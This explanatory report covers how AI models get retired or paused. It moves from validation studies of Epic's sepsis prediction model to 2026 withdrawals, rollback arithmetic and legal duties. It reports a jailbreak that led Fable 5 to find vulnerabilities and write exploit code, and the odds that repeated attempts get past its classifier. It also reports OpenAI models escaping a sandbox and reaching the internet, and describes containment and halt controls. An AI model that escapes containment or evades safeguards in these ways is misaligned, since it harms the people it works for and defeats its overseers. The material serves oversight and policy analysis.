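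Other hospitals had the same problem. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in the model's alerts across four health systems, even though cancelling planned operations had left them with fewer patients. Cancelling operations removes relatively healthy patients, which would raise the share of patients with an alert but not the number of alerts.

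Michigan's decision was reasonable. Epic had built the model before the pandemic, and retraining it would have required data on a disease that was only a few months old. Staff could still look for sepsis themselves. But Finlayson and colleagues give no figures for how many alerts were false or how patients fared without them, so it is unclear how much the decision helped.

The deactivation was also temporary. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that version 1 was triggering alerts at Michigan until the hospital adopted version 2 in November 2024. They don't say when or why the hospital had switched version 1 back on.

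### The 2021 validation

By then, researchers at Michigan had published a damaging test of version 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

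At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

Clinicians already knew about many of those cases. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 flagged stays. Those 183 were 7% of all the sepsis patients, though some news reports incorrectly gave 7% as the model's success rate among patients whom clinicians had missed.

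### Why Epic's figures were higher

In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, gave two reasons why the model was less accurate than Epic had claimed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

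The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which version 1 did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before doctors ordered tests or treatment. The researchers thought some of the model's inputs might reflect clinicians' own suspicions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC in that study fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

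University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports that version 1 did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. TechTarget reports that the average across published studies was below Epic's own figures, as was a single result from a large teaching hospital that might, for that reason, have been unrepresentative.

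Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Epic rejected the charge of secrecy as well, telling Fierce Healthcare, in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that customers could see the full formula.

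The point about the threshold is weak because the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen. The hospital's threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed more than 67% of cases. The 183 patients are a better argument because early treatment might have saved some of them, though that depends on whether busy staff would have taken the other 6,788 alerts seriously.

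### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. Version 2, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of simple decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records.

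Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and version 1's from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold.

The results still varied widely between sites, as these figures for version 2 show:

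| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. This is the practical argument for local validation, testing a model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

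False alarms remained a serious problem. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Version 2 can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

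The contribution of local retraining to the improvement is less clear. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local retraining at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86, well within the range of the retrained versions. This suggests that Epic's new design and training data account for much of the gain, but confirming it would require testing the model with and without local retraining on the same patients.

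Tuttle and colleagues also scored every prediction separately, instead of crediting the model for one good warning per patient. The AUC then fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could block a later correct warning. Studies elsewhere found that retrained versions did much better on single predictions, but those studies calculated the AUC differently.

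Dutta and colleagues ran a locally retrained version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England, before deciding whether to use it. Its AUC was 0.89 on Sepsis-3 and ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis. But more than two-thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and most of these patients were easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted from that department, the AUC was 0.75. The 0.63 from 2021 covered only hospitalised patients, so comparing it with the overall figure would exaggerate the progress.

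Version 2 seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. In the four-system study, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on a possible infection. Dutta and colleagues likewise found no drop in AUC for Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

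### Better prediction and better outcomes

Replacing version 1 improved prediction, but nobody has shown that it improved patients' outcomes. A correct alert helps only if a clinician sees it, acts sooner than they otherwise would, and has a treatment that works better when given earlier. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, one cannot use a model's accuracy on past records to estimate how many bad outcomes it would prevent.

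Version 2 might have helped clinicians act sooner, because when it was right, its score passed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before they first acted, depending on the site. But Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and Dutta and colleagues ran a silent test, which could not have affected care.

Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. Cull and colleagues (2023) reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on version 1. They compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes, so the result may be due to staff recording more mild cases as sepsis.

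Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients, of whom 20 die. After a campaign about sepsis, it records 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, plus 50 patients with mild sepsis, of whom one dies. Deaths are now 21 out of 150, and the odds of dying have fallen by 35%, although the hospital's care has not saved any additional patients.

A randomised trial avoids this problem because the two groups of patients are in the hospital at the same time. Wong and colleagues cite a 2022 trial by Tarabichi and colleagues that tested whether sending sepsis warnings to doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department would get antibiotics to patients sooner. A similar trial comparing version 1 with version 2 would show whether the replacement helped patients.

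### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

If clinicians act on a warning model's correct alert and prevent the illness, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records because no illness followed it.

Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without alerts. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The table shows what the hospital would record if treatment after an alert prevented none, half or 90% of those 80 cases.

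| Flagged cases prevented | Sepsis cases recorded | Share of cases flagged | Share of alerts that look correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 40% |
| Half | 60 | 67% | 20% |
| 90% | 28 | 29% | 4% |

The model predicts equally well in every row, but its measured performance is worst where it helps patients most. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) produced the same effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* by simulating extra treatment in the records used to test a published model. The model's measured accuracy fell sharply, although its ability to predict had not changed. They warn that hospitals could respond by updating or abandoning a model that works.

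Ansari and colleagues show how to correct the figures with an estimate of how many cases would have occurred without the model:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + (cases prevented ÷ patients flagged)

In the middle row, that is 20% + 40 ÷ 200, or 40%. But the hospital can't observe the cases it prevented, so it has to estimate them from how well the treatment works and how much more often clinicians now use it. The estimate will be wrong if the data leave out important differences between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

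The number of patients who develop sepsis without an alert needs no correction, because the alerts did not affect their care. It is 20 out of 800 in all three rows. If that number rises while the patients stay much the same, the model is probably getting worse.

Retraining on the altered records can cause harm. In the last row, the flagged patients had a 40% risk of sepsis, but only 4% developed it because clinicians treated the rest in time. A model retrained on those records would predict a 4% risk for such patients. If the hospital sends alerts at a predicted risk of 10%, the new model would flag none of them, clinicians would stop intervening, and the number of sepsis cases would return to 100. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) compare this to concluding that people no longer need flu vaccines because vaccination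 has made flu rare.

They also analyse what happens when an organisation keeps retraining in this way:

new predicted risk = h(previous predicted risk)

The function h slopes downward because a higher predicted risk leads to more treatment and therefore fewer recorded cases. In the example, h(40%) = 4% and h(4%) = 40%, so each retraining would undo the previous one. Liley and colleagues prove that predictions can alternate between two values in this way indefinitely. If the response to the alerts is weaker, the predictions converge, but to a value that includes the effect of the alerts.

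The problem also arises outside sepsis care. In Scotland, family doctors can already see a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission and may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes the score's replacement, acknowledges that this could affect the new version.

A model can also look accurate because doctors act on its predictions. If they withhold treatment from patients it predicts will die, more of those patients will die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment while harming patients, and that a fall in accuracy can be a sign that it is helping them.

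Alerts from Epic's model could bias its measured performance in either direction. Successful alerts would make the version that triggers them look worse. But under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders, making the same version look better. In the four-system study, this second effect could have favoured version 2 over the silent version 1. Wong and colleagues point out that recorded sepsis rates didn't change noticeably when version 2 arrived, so the bias was probably small. The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoided both problems.

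The trap is also unlikely to explain version 1's poor result in 2021, because a model that finds few patients whom clinicians have overlooked can't prevent many cases. For the same reason, its alerts probably did little damage to the records that hospitals used to retrain version 2. The danger will be greater when hospitals retrain or replace a model whose warnings work.

### How hospitals decide to retire a model

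The advice for hospitals deals more with noticing problems than with deciding when to abandon a model. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a committee that monitors each model and makes it easy for clinicians to report odd behaviour. The remedy should depend on the cause. If a disease has become more or less common, the hospital can first recalibrate the model by adjusting its scores to match the new risk. After an unexpected event such as a pandemic, it may need to deactivate the model temporarily or retrain it. Finlayson and colleagues set no level of performance below which a hospital should retire a model permanently.

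Many hospitals may not be monitoring their models closely enough to follow this advice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan to monitor them after deployment. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, has proposed retesting models periodically, and less often if they prove stable. Hospitals could retest models without seeing the supplier's code.

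In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 of Epic's model, about three years after its replacement came out. Some may have good reason to keep it, since version 1 reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four health systems. A hospital that has never tested the model on its own patients can't know whether it performs that well for them. Clinicians may also stop using a model without any formal decision to retire it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) notes that too many vague alerts lead staff to override them or turn them off.

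A hospital could measure what the alerts achieve by withholding them for a random group of patients. Ansari and colleagues consider this accurate but ethically difficult once clinicians rely on the model. Wong and colleagues faced a similar problem because their hospitals depended on the alerts too much to run both versions silently. A hospital could avoid that difficulty before any replacement by testing the new version silently while the old one stays in use.

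The decision to retire a model also depends on how much staff time its alerts take. Based on the 2021 figures, Michigan's staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis who wasn't getting prompt antibiotics. At ten minutes per check, that would take a little over six hours. Many hospitals would accept that workload to treat one such patient sooner, so even a model with an AUC of 0.63 might be worth keeping if nothing better were available and staff checked every alert. If staff had started ignoring the alerts, the model would interrupt their work with almost no benefit.

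## Models withdrawn or paused on safety grounds in 2026

In 2026 the US government and OpenAI stopped several AI models because the models seemed capable enough to be dangerous. Their good test scores were part of the concern. Hospitals, by contrast, switched off Epic's sepsis model because it performed badly.

### Why the government acted

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5, the public version, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

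On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

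Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not specify which military uses he meant. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that the regulation he cited concerns users from a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered foreign nationals from all countries, including allies.

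The immediate cause was probably a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found that a certain kind of prompt made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how the company responded. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios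 the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. That doesn't contradict Sacks, because officials could have approved the model and changed their minds after learning of the jailbreak.

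### The evidence for the danger

Most of the published technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight models it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep those particular abilities from attackers, who could get them from other models.

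These tests show that Amazon's examples were fairly harmless, but not how dangerous the technique was, because researchers don't need to choose a difficult target to prove that a safeguard can fail. A better test would be to use the same technique on problems that only Mythos 5 can solve and see whether Fable 5 then solves them too. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but gives no results from a test like this.

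The government has said much less. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, said that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that was CAISI's view of the original safeguards, it is hard to see why one narrow jailbreak justified a worldwide withdrawal. CAISI's own results would be better evidence than a summary by the company whose model it was testing.

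Anthropic's bad relations with the administration make the decision look more suspicious. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills, and that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the order. But OpenAI came under pressure too, and limited the launch of GPT-5.6 that month to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026).

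The jailbreak indicated a safety problem, but the public evidence for it is weak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic within two days of the order. Officials may have had classified evidence that would change this assessment.

### What changed before the models returned

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access for a list of approved organisations and its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter crediting Anthropic with "significant progress" and reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks". This order makes sense if the main fear was access by the wrong people, because a vetted company is less likely than an anonymous member of the public to be working for foreign intelligence.

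The exemption for employees fixed a problem in the original order, which Rozenshtein had warned could deny model access to some of the researchers best able to fix the safeguards.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This repair changed the harness, and Anthropic did not report any change to the model's weights. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

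The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but an attacker who keeps trying could still get through. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic monitors for misuse, so it might stop the attacker first. More importantly, it says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

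The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users get answers from the weaker Opus 4.8 more often. A developer comparing versions needs to distinguish the effect of such a safeguard from a fault, since removing the safeguard would improve the scores but bring back the risk.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The specific terms of those commitments remain undisclosed, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order and dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, but outsiders can't tell whether the fix alone would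 have been enough to restore access.

It is even harder to tell whether the withdrawal prevented any harm, because an attack that never happened can't be counted. The order may have sped up the fix. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act, the government got a fix that it couldn't get by asking. But the order also took the models away from people who were using them to find and repair vulnerabilities, and Anthropic might have built the classifier just as quickly with Fable 5 still running.

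### An unpublished standard

No published standard specified what finding would lead the government to withdraw Anthropic's models. Ten days before the withdrawal order, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. That executive order did not require developers to get permission to release their models.

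The Commerce Department instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

Its legal difficulty was that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Giving the weights to a foreign employee of Anthropic would fit this rule well, but an ordinary user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which the department had treated as a service outside the rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access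 under export controls, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

The department could reply that a foreign company could send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, so access would eventually transfer the technology. It could also argue, a point Rozenshtein raises, that some answers are themselves controlled information, for instance if they explain how to build a cyber weapon. This second argument would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking every foreigner. No court settled the question, because the customer's lawsuit ended when the models became available again.

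Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter in which two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other available models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria the department would use to restore access. Developers would need these answers to know how to avoid or end a withdrawal.

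Four months after the order, the administration had still not published its framework, leaving it unclear which models it covers and even who is allowed to read it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the framework in early August, and argues that it is "voluntary" in name only. Kessler's testimony to Congress supports that reading. He said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the executive order.

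Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
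- how easily other people could discover it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the others, since asking a model to fix flaws in code takes little skill. A published scale would show where the two sides disagreed. But because the companies drafting the scale would also be judged by it, the government would need to be able to test their scores.

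### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused its own work twice in the following months. The models were still in development, so no customers lost a service they relied on. A mistaken pause would therefore do much less harm than a mistaken withdrawal, so OpenAI could justify a pause with weaker evidence.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI was moving resources to safety.

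OpenAI had published part of this trigger more than a year earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High level. For a model that reaches the Critical level, it also requires them during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. In August, OpenAI acted on signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level, without waiting for proof, which is sensible when the danger could arise during training.

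But OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached the level. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders could read the rule but could not check the evidence about Astra. In June, they could examine some of the evidence but had no rule to compare it with.

In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The plan it published in August had listed "Securing our research environments" first. That work may have been unfinished, or the model may have found a different weakness. Either way, the end of the first pause was not good evidence that OpenAI could contain its models.

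### Conditions for restarting

On 28 September, three days before work resumed, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases, but OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" for AI, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. A complete safety case is therefore unlikely to have supported the restart on 1 October.

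OpenAI gave a fuller account of its controls on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before the model is released to the public. OpenAI trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and its strongest models keep testing the containment for weaknesses. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

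These controls fit the September incident well. Cutting the connection removes the most direct route to the internet, and the automatic stop covers the possibility that a model finds another. The 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay, though:

time at risk = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, a faster switch would have saved almost no time, because nearly all the delay came from detecting the problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI's automatic stop removes the need for that decision, but it works only if monitoring detects what the model has done.

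OpenAI published this account seven weeks after it resumed training, so it is better evidence of the rules in November than of what the company had to show on 1 October. At the start of the next pause, OpenAI could publish its conditions for restarting, then report at the end how it met each one. Outsiders would still need access to its systems to confirm that the controls worked, but they could at least see whether OpenAI had lowered its standards under pressure to resume.

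### Legal duties to withdraw or report

European law comes closest to a general duty to withdraw a faulty AI system. Under Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, a provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring or credit scoring, must act immediately if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act. It must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell the organisations that use it. In the Act's terms, withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new users and recalling it takes it away from existing ones, and switching off Fable 5 did both.

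If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The duty to investigate is valuable because it makes it harder for the provider to satisfy regulators by removing something that was not at fault.

Article 20 could also apply to a model that merely performs badly. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and their providers to declare how accurate they are. A European supplier might therefore have a reason to act if a hospital measured much lower accuracy than the supplier had declared, as Michigan did with its sepsis model.

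The EU had planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them by at least 16 months. The duties also don't directly cover a general-purpose model such as Fable 5 unless someone builds it into a high-risk system. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

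American state laws on frontier AI require developers to report serious incidents, but not to withdraw the model involved.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the developer must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law |
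| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A request from the European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | August 2026 for enforcement |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A critical safety incident | Report it within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Report it within 72 hours | January 2027 |

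Most categories of critical safety incident under California law require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun to cause harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Amazon's jailbreak, as Anthropic describes it, would not have qualified. The state also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a report would not by itself let outsiders check a developer's account.

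California's law can still make a developer's own promises binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies parts of the *Preparedness Framework* to meet this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If a developer commits in its framework to stop training at a certain level of danger, California can penalise it for continuing. However, the developer chooses that level and can reduce its obligations by promising less.

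## Rules for choosing between keeping, retraining and rolling back

Most disappointing models do nothing an AI incident law would cover, so developers have to set their own standards for when to act. They usually have to decide before they know whether a recent change caused the problem, but they can use a short calculation to work out how sure they need to be.

### How sure to be before rolling back

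Let p be the probability that the change is causing the harm, and L the net loss from keeping the change if it is. If the change is not the cause, reversing it gives up a benefit, G. The switch itself causes a loss, S, in either case. L, G and S must be measured in the same unit, such as money or bad answers.

expected cost of keeping = p × L

expected cost of rolling back = (1 − p) × G + S

Rolling back is cheaper when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × G + S. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

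roll back if p > (G + S) ÷ (L + G)

Much weaker evidence is enough to justify a reversal when a real fault would do grave harm. Suppose G is 1 and S is 0.5. If the harm from a real fault would be 10, the threshold is 1.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.14. If the harm would be only 1, the threshold is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75.

Suppose one in ten similar updates has been faulty, so p starts at 0.10. The developer then receives complaints that are three times as likely if the update is faulty as if it isn't. The odds of a fault rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which makes p 0.25. The developer should roll back if L is 10 but not if L is 1.

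The same arithmetic shows how strong the evidence would have to be in each case:

| Loss if the change is at fault, L | Threshold for p | How much likelier the evidence must be under a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 0.38 | 5.4 times |
| 1 | 0.75 | 27 times |

In practice all four inputs are rough estimates, and p is easy to overstate because it is the probability both that something is wrong and that the change being rolled back caused it. A developer might be 90% sure that users are getting worse answers, but only 30% sure that, if so, the latest weights are to blame and not something in the harness. For a rollback of the weights, p is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27.

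L should include only harm that the rollback would prevent. L is smaller if the old version shares some of the fault, as the restored GPT-4o did in April 2025. It also excludes harm already done. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that restoring an agent's old configuration does not reverse what the agent has already done to other systems.

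A developer can also test first and decide afterwards. Suppose a test would settle the question, but a share w of the loss L would occur while it ran. If the change turns out to be innocent, the developer keeps it and loses nothing, so:

expected cost of testing first = p × (w × L + S)

If p is 0.25 and L is 10, rolling back at once costs 0.75 + 0.5, or 1.25. Testing first costs less if less than 45% of the loss would occur during the test. If L is 100, that limit falls to 4.5%. A developer facing a serious harm should therefore wait for a test only if the test is quick.

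### How many answers a test needs

Small quality drops take a surprising amount of data to detect. If a is the share of good answers from the old version and b the share from the new one, a standard approximation is:

answers needed per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. To detect a fall from 90% to 88%, the formula requires about 3,800 answers from each version. A benchmark of 500 questions would detect that fall only about one time in six, so finding "no significant difference" there is weak evidence that performance hasn't dropped.

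The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the size of the fault roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. A fault that ruins 0.8% of answers, the share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic initially misrouted in August 2025, would lower a 90% success rate to 89.28%. Detecting that drop would take about 28,000 answers per version.

Even that number assumes the answers are independent. Lonkar warns that treating several test cases from one user's session as independent understates the uncertainty. If each user supplies ten answers and the correlation between them is 0.2, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many answers, or nearly 80,000. Faults that persist across a user's messages, as the misrouting did, strengthen this correlation.

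### Running both versions at once

Giving the old and new versions the same requests, as no club can do with two managers, reduces the amount of data needed.

Suppose that out of every 100 requests, both versions get the same 87 right and the same 9 wrong, the old version alone gets 3 right, and the new version alone gets 1 right. The totals are 90% and 88%, as before, but only the four disagreements show which version is better. Under these assumptions, the developer needs about 780 requests, each answered by both versions, instead of 3,800 answers from each version on separate requests. The size of the reduction depends on how often the versions succeed and fail together. If one version's success on a request were independent of the other's, running both on the same requests would not reduce the number of answers needed.

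The user sees only one of the two versions' answers, so the developer can't observe how people would have reacted to the other or what they would have asked next. The method is also awkward for agents that take actions, since two versions can't both edit the same customer's record. Lonkar suggests having a person approve the new version's actions, or running it without letting it act.

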